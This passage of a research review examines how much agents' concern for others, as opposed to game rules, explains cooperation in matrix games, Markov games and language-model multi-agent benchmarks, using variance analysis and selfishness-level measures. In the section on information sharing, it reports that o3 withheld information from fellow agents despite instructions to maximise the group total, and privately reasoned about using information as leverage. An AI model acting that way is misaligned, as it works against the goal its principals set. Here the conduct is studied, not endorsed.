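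The split also depends on the measure. If we count cooperators in a pure equilibrium, the count is zero at the start, one with concern alone, zero with the fine alone, and two with both, so concern gets three-quarters of the credit. If we ask only whether a player would cooperate with a known defector, concern gets all of it, since the fine alone still leaves a gain of 0.1 from defecting.

Geneticists have had a similar argument about genes and environments. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), Lewontin criticised the use of analysis of variance to apportion causes. The technique divides the variation in an outcome into parts associated with each factor and with their interaction. As *Diversity and its causes* recounts, Lewontin had already attacked Arthur Jensen's claim that genes explained a difference in educability between Black and white people.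 He then made the general point that the division depends on which genotypes and environments are in the population, and how common each is.

The same thing happens with concern and the fine. Suppose that in a large population of player pairs, half have concern and half, chosen independently, face the fine. Concern, the fine and their interaction then each account for a third of the variation in whether cooperation dominates. If 90% of the pairs have concern and half face the fine, the fine accounts for 82% of the variation and concern for 9%. If we swap those proportions, concern accounts for 82%. The payoffs are the same in all three populations, but when nearly every pair has concern, whether cooperation dominates depends mostly on whether the pair faces the fine.

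Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, distinguishes individual cases from populations. It is widely accepted that it makes no sense to credit genes over environment, or the reverse, for one individual's trait, because the two are entangled. Across a population, one may still be responsible for more of the variation, though Northcott argues in a related article that analysis of variance measures even that poorly. So if one pair of players has both concern and a fine, there may be no fact about how much each contributed, but we can still say what would happen without either one.

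Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, also criticizes Lewontin's own examples for blurring the difference between effects and measurable factors. A researcher can see that crop varieties do better in some places than others without knowing which genes or soil conditions are responsible. Likewise, if restraint changes when one agent replaces another in an experiment, something about the agents matters, but it could be their skill, memory or beliefs instead of their motives.

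### Changing both the agents and the environment

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, varied both the agents' motives and the game's structure in a simulated fishery. Ten agents shared a lake that could hold 300 fish. The stock's growth rate was 0.2 in a harsh environment and 0.6 in a rich one. Every agent had to eat a fixed amount each round, and the researchers measured success by how long the group lasted before the stock collapsed or someone starved.

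The first experiments used agents that followed simple rules and could copy more successful neighbours. Altruists began with a fishing effort between 0.2 and 0.5, and selfish agents began between 0.7 and 1. Over 100 runs of each combination, altruistic groups lasted longer than selfish ones in the harsh environment. Selfish groups lasted longer in the rich one, where altruists sometimes caught too little to live on, and mixed groups did best.

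Replacing selfish agents with altruists therefore had opposite effects in the two environments, so an average over both would be misleading. But this is weak evidence about motives. Gupta and colleagues defined altruists partly by how little they fished, so the experiment tested whether built-in restraint helped agents survive. The two types also differed in how readily they punished others, and the paper's text and parameter list are inconsistent about which type punished more.

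A second experiment came closer to varying motives. It used seven language models and gave each agent a starting belief, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Take as much as you can before others do". Groups were entirely altruistic, entirely selfish or evenly mixed, and each combination had ten runs of up to 50 rounds.

| Source of variation in survival time | Harsh environment | Rich environment |
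|---|---|---|
| Which language model | 6% (p = 0.031) | 28% (p < 0.001) |
| Proportion of altruists | 2% (p = 0.106) | 2% (p = 0.030) |
| Interaction between the two | 11% (p = 0.012) | 4% (p = 0.449) |

In the harsh environment, an altruistic start helped the larger models, while groups of smaller models collapsed early whatever their starting belief. The same seven models accounted for 6% of the variation in one environment and 28% in the other, as Lewontin warned could happen. Gupta and colleagues analysed the environments separately, so the interaction in the table is between the model and its starting belief. It does not establish that the effect of altruism reversed between environments, although it did reverse for the simpler agents.

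They also changed the institutions in the game. Normally, agents could see how well others were doing and vote on a common policy. Groups with neither feature survived 16.2 rounds on average, compared with 21.0 across all these tests. When agents could vote but not learn from each other's results, groups that started selfish lasted 38 rounds on average, compared with 27 for all groups under that arrangement. A group's starting belief was therefore a poor guide to how it would fare unless the rules were also known.

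### The same models under different rules

*CoopEval* tests structure more cleanly. Six language models played a prisoner's dilemma, a traveller's dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public goods game. The researchers prompted every model to maximise its own points. They then changed the rules while keeping the underlying payoffs, and had the models play in every combination.

The scores below put all four games on one scale, where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

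| Rules added to the game | Average score | Lowest-scoring model | Highest-scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | GPT-4o, −0.13 | GPT-5.2, 0.14 |
| Repeated rounds with the same partners | 0.59 | GPT-4o, 0.50 | Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning, 0.65 |
| New partners, whose past moves are visible | 0.32 | Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning, 0.20 | Qwen3-30B, 0.40 |
| The same, with the history of their past partners | 0.23 | Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning, 0.09 | Qwen3-30B, 0.32 |
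| A mediator that can play on agents' behalf | 0.70 | GPT-4o, 0.24 | Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, 0.87 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 0.80 | GPT-4o, 0.45 | Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning, 1.14 |

The rise from 0.07 to 0.80 is an effect of the rules, because the models, their instructions and the underlying payoffs stayed the same. However, the rules alone did not determine the outcome. *CoopEval* proves that repetition, the fuller record of past play, mediators and contracts can all support full cooperation in equilibrium, provided that repeated games are likely enough to continue, but their average scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.80. Universal defection is also still an equilibrium under all of them, so we cannot predict from the equilibria alone which one these models will reach.

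The effect of the rules also varied between models. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned the most under contracts and the least when it met new partners. GPT-4o had a negative score in the original games partly because it cooperated about half the time in most of the games with partners that defected, so its score is a misleading measure of restraint.

Since every model had the same selfish instructions, the comparison cannot show how much a change in motives would have mattered. The agents also helped write the rules by proposing and voting on the contracts and the mediators' plans. In the public goods game, 94% of contract proposals would have made cooperation at least as good as any alternative, whatever the others did. In the trust game, five of the six models wrote a working contract only 50% to 67% of the time. Replacing the models would therefore change both the rules and how the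 agents play under them.

The rules can also change which agents remain. In a further calculation, models that earned more became more common. The average score rose to at least 0.99 with repetition, mediators or contracts, but in the original games the less selfish models died out and the average fell to 0.02.

### Failures without a temptation to defect

If an agent gains nothing by withholding help, the usual structural explanation for a failure to cooperate doesn't apply. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built such a setting in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. Ten copies of a language model had tasks that required information held by the others. Sending information was free, and the sender kept its own copy. Each agent earned revenue only from the tasks it completed, but all the agents were instructed to maximise the group's total.

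The best policy for an agent is to ask for everything it needs, answer every request and submit its tasks promptly. A group of simple programs that did this completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. The language models completed between 6% and 79% of that number. The rules and instructions were the same, so these differences must come from the models.

To find out whether the agents were unwilling or unable, Yadav and colleagues had a program handle one side of the exchange at a time. When the program made all the requests, the agents still had to decide whether to answer. When the program answered all the requests, the agents still had to ask for the right information and submit their work. In a separate test, agents received a bonus of $1,000, a tenth of the revenue from a task, for each piece of information they shared.

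| Model | Normal output | Output with automatic requests | Output with automatic answers | Change in normal output with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | +1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | −4.7% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | +19.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | +74.5% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | +190.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% | +20.3% |

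The first three columns of figures are percentages of the best possible output. OpenAI's o3 reached 95% when the other agents' help was automatic, so it could do the work, but it often failed to help them. In 39% of its private reasoning, it wrote explicitly about withholding information or using it as leverage. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. GPT-4.1-mini performed badly with either kind of automation, so it failed mainly because it lacked competence.

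The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. It answered about 95% of requests in normal play, yet its output fell from 50% to 17% when the program made the requests. Yadav and colleagues attribute such shortfalls to a lack of cooperation. But the program also changed the agents' situation by asking all the listed holders for each missing piece every round, and o3-mini may have handled that badly.

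The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, so a change in the rules can correct a failure that comes from the agent. Even when sending is free, an agent can have a strategic reason to withhold information, because over 20 rounds it might hope to get something in return. o3 described one piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". That could reflect a mistaken belief about how the others would behave rather than a lack of interest in the group's total. The experiment shows that the failure comes from the model, but not which of the model's beliefs or motives caused it.

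### Moving trained agents into new games

An agent should carry a motive from one situation to another, so researchers can also look for a motive with a transplant test. They train agents in one setting, stop the training, and then give the agents new partners or new rules. Baker ran such a test by ending the sharing of rewards, and Tennant and colleagues ran one with four new games.

The test is informative only if different motives would lead to different actions in the new setting. Suppose agents trained with a concern weight of 0.3 leave the last apple in each patch of Commons Harvest, and a researcher then changes the rules so that apples always grow back. Eating the last apple now does no lasting harm. An agent that wants what its training rewarded would eat it, because it gives more weight to its own meal than to a neighbour's. An agent with a habit of sparing last apples would still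 leave it.

The agent also has to know that the rules have changed. If nothing on the screen shows the change, a caring agent will leave the apple because it still believes that taking it would kill the patch. The researcher should also move some selfishly trained agents into the new game, since an agent might leave apples just because its surroundings confuse it.

Language models are easier to test because they can read the new rules. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave five models a game in which six players each start with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, every player contributes 0, 2 or 4 to a common pool. If the pool reaches 120, all players keep what they have left. If it falls short, they lose everything with probability $p$. If nobody contributes, each player keeps $40(1-p)$ on average, compared with 20 if they split the 120 equally, so contributing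 is better for the group only if $p$ is above 0.5.

When $p$ is zero, there is no loss to prevent and a contribution benefits nobody, but four of the five models still contributed. The table gives the average total contribution per player, first with the ordinary prompt and then with a more neutral one, which added that the player cared only about its own final cash payoff.

| Model | Ordinary prompt, p = 0 | Own payoff only, p = 0 | Own payoff only, p = 0.1 | Own payoff only, p = 0.9 |
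|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Neither concern for others nor the game's incentives can explain a contribution that helps nobody, which Huynh and colleagues call a default. Tested only at high risk, where equal shares are best for the group, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite would have looked like a careful cooperator. Stating the goal almost eliminated its contributions at zero risk, but the model still contributed about 20 at a risk of 0.1.

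Misunderstanding does not fully explain this pattern. In separate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy had the higher expected payoff and changed their answers as the risk changed. Their contributions in the same games hardly changed. A very cautious player might accept a lower average payoff to avoid a small risk of losing everything, but caution cannot explain contributing when the risk is zero.

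The models did respond to their partners. Huynh and colleagues placed each one among five scripted players that always contributed 0, 2 or 4. For every model except Grok 4.20, partner type accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions, and the level of risk and its interaction with partner type accounted for at most 5%. These percentages depend on which partners and risks the researchers chose. But risk would have explained half of the variation for a player that always made the best response in the same games, so the models were clearly neglecting it.

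They also tested the effect of replacing one agent with Qwen3-235B under the same rules, and found that the harm depended on the other agents. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target. With one replaced, only 11 of 30 games succeeded, because Qwen3-235B usually contributed nothing in the last round and the others had left no margin. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20, which contributed more than necessary, could still reach the target after the same replacement.

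### Agents as systems that would adapt

A contribution that stays the same when the risk disappears is probably not an attempt to avoid the risk. Kenton and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse on a strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right, but the ground is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this, it will start choosing left.

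Kenton and colleagues represent such a system with a graph. It has variables for what happens, such as the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each variable has a mechanism, which describes how its value is determined. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and draws an arrow from it to the mouse's decision rule if the rule changes in response. The mouse adapts to changes in both the ice and the location of the cheese. But it stops adapting to the ice if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The experimenter can conclude that the mouse values position only as a means of getting cheese.

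The same procedure could distinguish concern for a partner from self-interest. Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 has a concern weight of 0.3 and faces a partner that always defects. The agent cooperates, because it values getting 0 while the partner gets 5 at 1.5, and mutual defection at only 1. If the rules change so that the partner gets 1 whatever the agent does, cooperation is worth only 0.3 to the agent, so it defects. A selfish agent would defect in both cases.

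An agent that helps its partner only because it expects repayment might still respond to changes in what the partner receives. The experimenter can check by preventing repayment and making sure the agent knows. If the agent still responds to those changes, it values the partner's reward for its own sake. This test is more informative than the reward formula or a record of the agent's moves because it shows what the agent would do if the consequences were different.

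Most trained policies would fail the test, because they no longer adapt once training stops. Kenton and colleagues compare them to a thermostat connected to a heater that someone has altered to cool the room. The thermostat carries on as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. They therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, and likewise a policy together with its training, but usually not the frozen policy alone. For an agent trained in Commons Harvest, the aim of feeding a neighbour might belong to the whole training system, even if the final policy has only a habit of leaving apples.

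The modeller still has to choose the variables, and a bad choice can lead to the wrong motive being attributed to an agent. Kenton and colleagues warn that if a graph leaves out what an agent ultimately values, the procedure will treat the causes of what was left out as valuable in themselves. If a graph included the partner's reward but left out the repayments it leads to, a self-interested agent could appear to care about its partner.

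The procedure can also miscount agents. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a human and a robot share the same utility, and the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. The same would happen with two players who each care about both players' extrinsic rewards, if those rewards were the final variables in the graph. If each player's training reward were added as a separate variable, the procedure would identify two agents. Whether something counts as a decision or a goal therefore depends on the frame, which here is the choice of variables. Abel and colleagues later argued that agency in general depends on the frame.

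The graphs also don't measure how much each cause contributes. If a player cares about its partner's reward and also faces a fine, arrows would run to its decision rule from the mechanisms that set its own reward and its partner's. The arrows would show that the player responds to both, but not how much of its restraint is due to each.

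## How much concern for others a game requires

When concern and a fine produce restraint only in combination, there may be no fact about how much each contributed. An analyst can more easily find how much concern a given material game requires for cooperation, by keeping the rules and extrinsic rewards fixed and raising the concern weight until cooperation is worthwhile. The result is an amount of motive, but it describes the game's structure because it is the same whoever plays. It does not measure how much concern any actual players have.

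### Three measures applied to two matrices

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, give each player a fraction $\sigma$ of the group's total reward on top of its own:

$$u_i = r_i + \sigma \sum_j r_j$$

The selfishness level is the smallest $\sigma$ at which an outcome with the highest possible total is a pure Nash equilibrium. For each such outcome, the $\sigma$ needed is the largest ratio of a player's gain from deviating to the group's resulting loss.

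In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects on a cooperator gains 2 and lowers the total from 6 to 5, so the selfishness level is 2. With payoffs 5, 4, 3 and 0, the defector gains 1 and lowers the total from 8 to 5, so the level is 1/3. For two players, a selfishness level of $\sigma$ corresponds to a concern weight of $\sigma/(1+2\sigma)$, so greed disappears at a weight of 0.4 in the first game and 0.2 in the second.

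Xu and colleagues express the same condition as an altruism level, the fraction of the other player's reward that a player adds to its own full reward. With ordinary payoffs, the levels are 2/3 and 1/4, which again correspond to concern weights of 0.4 and 0.2. Their logarithmic version cannot be used for either matrix because the sucker's payoff is 0, which has no logarithm. Adding a constant to every payoff avoids this problem, but the logarithmic threshold then depends on the constant. For the first matrix, it is about 0.29 after adding 1 and about 0.55 after adding 10, whereas the threshold for ordinary payoffs does not change.

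Willis and colleagues set a stricter condition in their 2023 paper. Each player keeps a share of its own reward, and the rest is divided equally among the others. The self-interest level, $s^*$, is the largest share that players can keep for which cooperation is still the better choice whatever the others do. Games that require less concern for others therefore have a higher self-interest level but a lower selfishness level.

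| Measure | What cooperation must be | Payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | Payoffs 5, 4, 3, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfishness level | An equilibrium | 2 (concern weight 0.4) | 1/3 (concern weight 0.2) |
| Altruism level, ordinary payoffs | An equilibrium | 2/3 (concern weight 0.4) | 1/4 (concern weight 0.2) |
| Self-interest level | Better whatever the others do | 0.6 (concern weight 0.4) | None up to equal concern |

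The second matrix is the easier game by the equilibrium standard but much harder by the stricter one. Cooperation dominates only above a concern weight of 0.6, where each player cares more about the other than about itself. Willis and colleagues would not call this game a social dilemma, because they require every switch to cooperation to raise the group's total, and here a lone switch from mutual defection lowers it. In games that meet their requirement, equal concern for oneself and others is always enough to make cooperation dominant.

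*The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) shows when the two standards agree. If S is 0 and players have just enough concern to remove greed, fear also disappears as long as P is no larger than T − R. The first matrix meets this condition, since P is 1 and T − R is 2. In the second, P is 3 and T − R is 1, so fear remains and the game becomes a Stag Hunt.

The equilibrium standard is enough if players already expect each other to cooperate. Willis and colleagues object that it guarantees little otherwise. Their example is a three-player game in which the total reward is highest when exactly two players cooperate. If everyone keeps 60% of their reward and shares the rest equally, each of the three best outcomes is an equilibrium, but the players don't know which of them should defect. They can agree on the defector beforehand and use unequal shares to make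 each player's assigned action a dominant strategy, but then each can keep only 3/11 of their reward.

### Temptation is only half of the ratio

The concern a game requires depends on both how tempting it is to defect and how much a player's choice affects others. In the first matrix, adding 10 to a player's payoff whenever their partner cooperates leaves selfish players' incentives unchanged. But it lowers the concern weight needed for cooperation from 0.4 to about 0.13, because defecting now lowers the other player's payoff by 13 instead of 3. Two games that selfish players would play identically can therefore require very different amounts of concern.

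For the same reason, adding players can make cooperation easier or harder. In one of Apt and Schäfer's games, each cooperator gives up 1 unit of reward, and every other player gains 2. With two players, cooperation is worthwhile if a player values its own reward at no more than twice the other's. With seven players, it is worthwhile even if a player values its own reward 12 times as much as each other player's, because six others benefit. In their public goods game, a contribution is multiplied by a fixed factor and divided among everyone, so adding players leaves the total benefit unchanged but reduces the contributor's share.

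The self-interest level also depends on who shares with whom. Willis and colleagues describe players in a ring, each of whom can take 1 for itself or give 3 to the next player. Ten players who share equally with everyone can keep only 25% of their rewards, but players in a ring of any size can keep 75% if each shares only with the player whose choice affects it. A low self-interest level under equal sharing may therefore mean that most of the shared reward goes to players whose choices don't affect the player sharing it.

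An exact threshold can also overstate how much concern players need to reach a good outcome. In Apt and Schäfer's version of the tragedy of the commons, each player takes a fraction $x_i$ of a resource and earns $x_i(1-\sum_j x_j)$. With two players, total earnings are highest if each takes 0.25. If one player takes 0.30 instead, that player gains 0.01 and the total falls by 0.0025, a ratio of 4. If the player takes 0.26, the gain is 0.0024 and the total falls by 0.0001, a ratio of 24. The ratio grows without limit as the excess shrinks, so the selfishness level is infinite, and only fully equal concern would make the best outcome an equilibrium. Yet with a concern weight of 0.4, each player takes about 0.27, and together they earn 99% of the maximum, compared with 89% for selfish players.

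### Estimating the level in Markov games

In a Markov game, nobody can list every policy and compare the payoffs. For two players, Roesch and colleagues suggest calculating the selfishness level at each state where the players' long-run totals form a social dilemma, then taking the largest value. A single opportunity for gross exploitation can therefore determine the level of the whole game. They found this too complex to calculate for Cleanup and Harvest, so they set $\sigma$ by hand. A value of 100 noticeably raised the group's total, but at that value an agent's own reward counts only 1% more than another's. The experiment shows that nearly equal concern is enough, but it doesn't establish the minimum needed.

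In 2025, Willis and colleagues estimated the threshold by training agents selfishly, then lowering the share $s$ that each kept and noting when the group began to cooperate. They deliberately started with selfish agents to make cooperation harder to reach. If these agents end up cooperating, that is evidence that no selfish equilibrium remains for them to get stuck in, but it doesn't prove that cooperation dominates.

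They used seven agents in Commons Harvest and Cleanup and five in a third game, Externality Mushrooms. Each agent had its own neural network and learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that limits how far each update can change the policy. The researchers used a curriculum, starting with one agent and adding the others one at a time. Each stage lasted 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps, and they repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds.

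In Commons Harvest, a lone agent collected more than any group. Groups of two to four still managed the apples well in all five runs, but with five or more agents the apples ran out and the total collected collapsed. As the group grew, each agent bore a smaller share of the later loss caused by the apples it took. In one recording of Cleanup, three of the seven agents cleaned the river at the start, left when apples appeared, and came back only when the apples stopped growing.

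The researchers then lowered $s$ in nine steps. At the start, an agent's own reward counted 20 times as much as any one other agent's, and by the end they counted equally. For each game, the researchers found the $s$ with the highest average total and compared the other values with it using Dunnett's test, which compares several groups with a single reference group. The estimate is the largest $s$ whose total was not significantly worse, with p = 0.1 as the cut-off.

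| Share kept, s | Own reward relative to one other agent's | Commons Harvest: mean total (standard deviation) | p | Cleanup: mean total (standard deviation) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 5 | 208 (231) | 0.01 | – | – |
| 0.33 | 3 | 295 (171) | 0.01 | 3,646 (416) | 0.00 |
| 0.29 | 2.5 | 540 (45) | Best | 4,173 (374) | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 510 (48) | 0.17 | 4,613 (439) | Best |
| 0.22 | 1.67 | 524 (30) | 0.27 | 4,289 (674) | 0.20 |
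| 0.18 | 1.33 | – | – | 4,313 (504) | 0.17 |

The self-interest level is therefore between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Cleanup. Each agent divides the rest among six others, so its own reward still counts for more than any one other agent's. The group recovered fully once another agent's apple was worth 40% as much to an agent as its own in Commons Harvest, and half as much in Cleanup. One Cleanup agent then became a full-time cleaner that ate no apples and got its reward from its share of everyone else's.

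The change in Commons Harvest is large and clear. The difference between the two games is much less certain because it depends on the cut-off for p. With the more usual cut-off of 0.05, a share of 0.29 would also have passed in Cleanup, so the two estimates would be the same.

Willis and colleagues checked the results with agents that had learned each game alone. These agents didn't learn to cooperate when they kept their whole reward, but they did at the estimated level and, more slowly, when they kept a share slightly above the estimated range. Agents that have already learned to act selfishly thus seem to need more concern for others than agents that have only played alone. In both games, the estimated level produced better results than a team reward, which gives every agent an equal share of the total. The researchers suggest that an agent learns more easily when its reward still depends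 mainly on its own actions.

In these experiments, "full cooperation" means the best result the algorithm achieved, which can be worse than the best the game allows. Even with a team reward, the seven agents in Commons Harvest together earned less than one agent had earned alone, so they would all have done better if six had stood idle in a corner while the seventh harvested.

### Externality Mushrooms

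In Externality Mushrooms, a red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2, divided equally among all five agents, so the eater gets 0.4. A blue one gives 3, divided among everyone except the eater. An orange one destroys red mushrooms. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes the game as a social dilemma, and *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) also treats it as one.

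Willis and colleagues found that sharing rewards made the results slightly worse in this game. To see why, they mixed two sets of trained agents in every proportion and measured what each kind earned. The cooperators had trained with the curriculum and ate more of the mushrooms that benefit everyone. The defectors had trained with all five agents present from the start and ate almost nothing but red mushrooms. An agent generally earned more for itself by cooperating. The group's total was highest with one defector, so the game also fails the requirement that every switch to cooperation raise the total.

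A selfish agent that looked far enough ahead would cooperate by eating green mushrooms, because eating them makes more mushrooms grow back. According to *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation*, eating a red mushroom produces 0.75 new red ones on average, while eating a green one produces 0.75 red and 1.2 green. If the five agents eat everything that grows, in equal amounts, then over two generations of new mushrooms the first eater gets a reward of about 1.26 from a red mushroom and its descendants. It gets about 1.46 from a green one and its green descendants, without counting the red mushrooms that also grow.

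PPO did not learn to prefer green mushrooms when all five agents were present from the start, because most of the benefit arrives many steps later, when other agents eat. The curriculum made this easier to learn by starting with a lone agent, which gets the full 2 from a green mushroom and only 1 from a red one. The agent can then keep choosing green as others join and its immediate share shrinks.

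Both sets of agents trained only on their own extrinsic reward, in the same five-player game and with the same algorithm, so neither an other-regarding term nor a difference in the rules can explain why one set ate green mushrooms and the other red. The learning process is therefore a third factor, alongside motive and structure. When $Y(a_1,g_0)$ is compared with $Y(a_0,g_0)$, the "effect of the agents" includes how they were trained as well as the reward they were trained to maximize.

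An observer who saw only the red-eating group would probably conclude that its agents were selfish and needed more concern for others. Giving them that concern might even get them to eat green mushrooms. A green mushroom gives its eater a reward of 0.4 however the agents share, because all five receive the same amount, while a red one gives its eater only $s$. Once $s$ falls below 0.4, green is better immediately, and an agent no longer has to look ahead. Willis and colleagues did not test this, since they introduced sharing only after the curriculum. If it is right, far-sighted agents would need no concern for others in this game, while short-sighted ones would need a good deal.

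### How far the estimates depend on the method

Other experiments also suggest that the algorithm matters. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024), two PPO agents could earn a combined 50 by always hunting together and 4 by foraging, but they did not consistently reach 50 even in versions of the game where they learned to hunt together some of the time. Xu and colleagues trained agents in Cleanup with several weights on the logarithms of other agents' expected totals. The best weight was 0.7 with an algorithm based on PPO and 0.5 with a simpler one, but training with the simpler algorithm was so unstable that the difference may be noise.

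*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a faster set of test environments, provides some support for the Cleanup estimate. The seven agents did best when they kept 25% of their rewards, and again did better than with a team reward. But the researchers tested only three levels of sharing between selfishness and a team reward, and they also used a version of PPO. Willis is also a co-author, so the result is a useful check on the software but only a weak check on the method.

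Using agents that take their motives from instructions can reduce the dependence on training. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) had the language model GPT-6 Luna play both cooperators, told to care about the whole group, and defectors, told to care only about their own score. The rewards and the rest of the prompt were the same for both. Both environments tested, one of them a version of Cleanup, qualified as social dilemmas. The result still depends on how well the model plays and how it interprets its instructions.

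Five seeds is a small sample for runs that vary as much as those in Commons Harvest at a share of 0.46, where the standard deviation was larger than the mean. The agents were also interchangeable, with the same abilities and random starting places. For unequal agents like those in *Fairness over Equality*, a single value of $s$ may be wasteful or unfair. Willis and colleagues suggest estimating a separate share for each type of agent.

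The measures also assume a particular kind of concern, in which an agent gives other agents' rewards a fixed weight. In the matrix with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a concern weight just above 0.4 makes cooperation dominant, but no amount of inequity aversion does. The amount of social motivation a game requires therefore depends on the kind of motivation and on how the agents learn.
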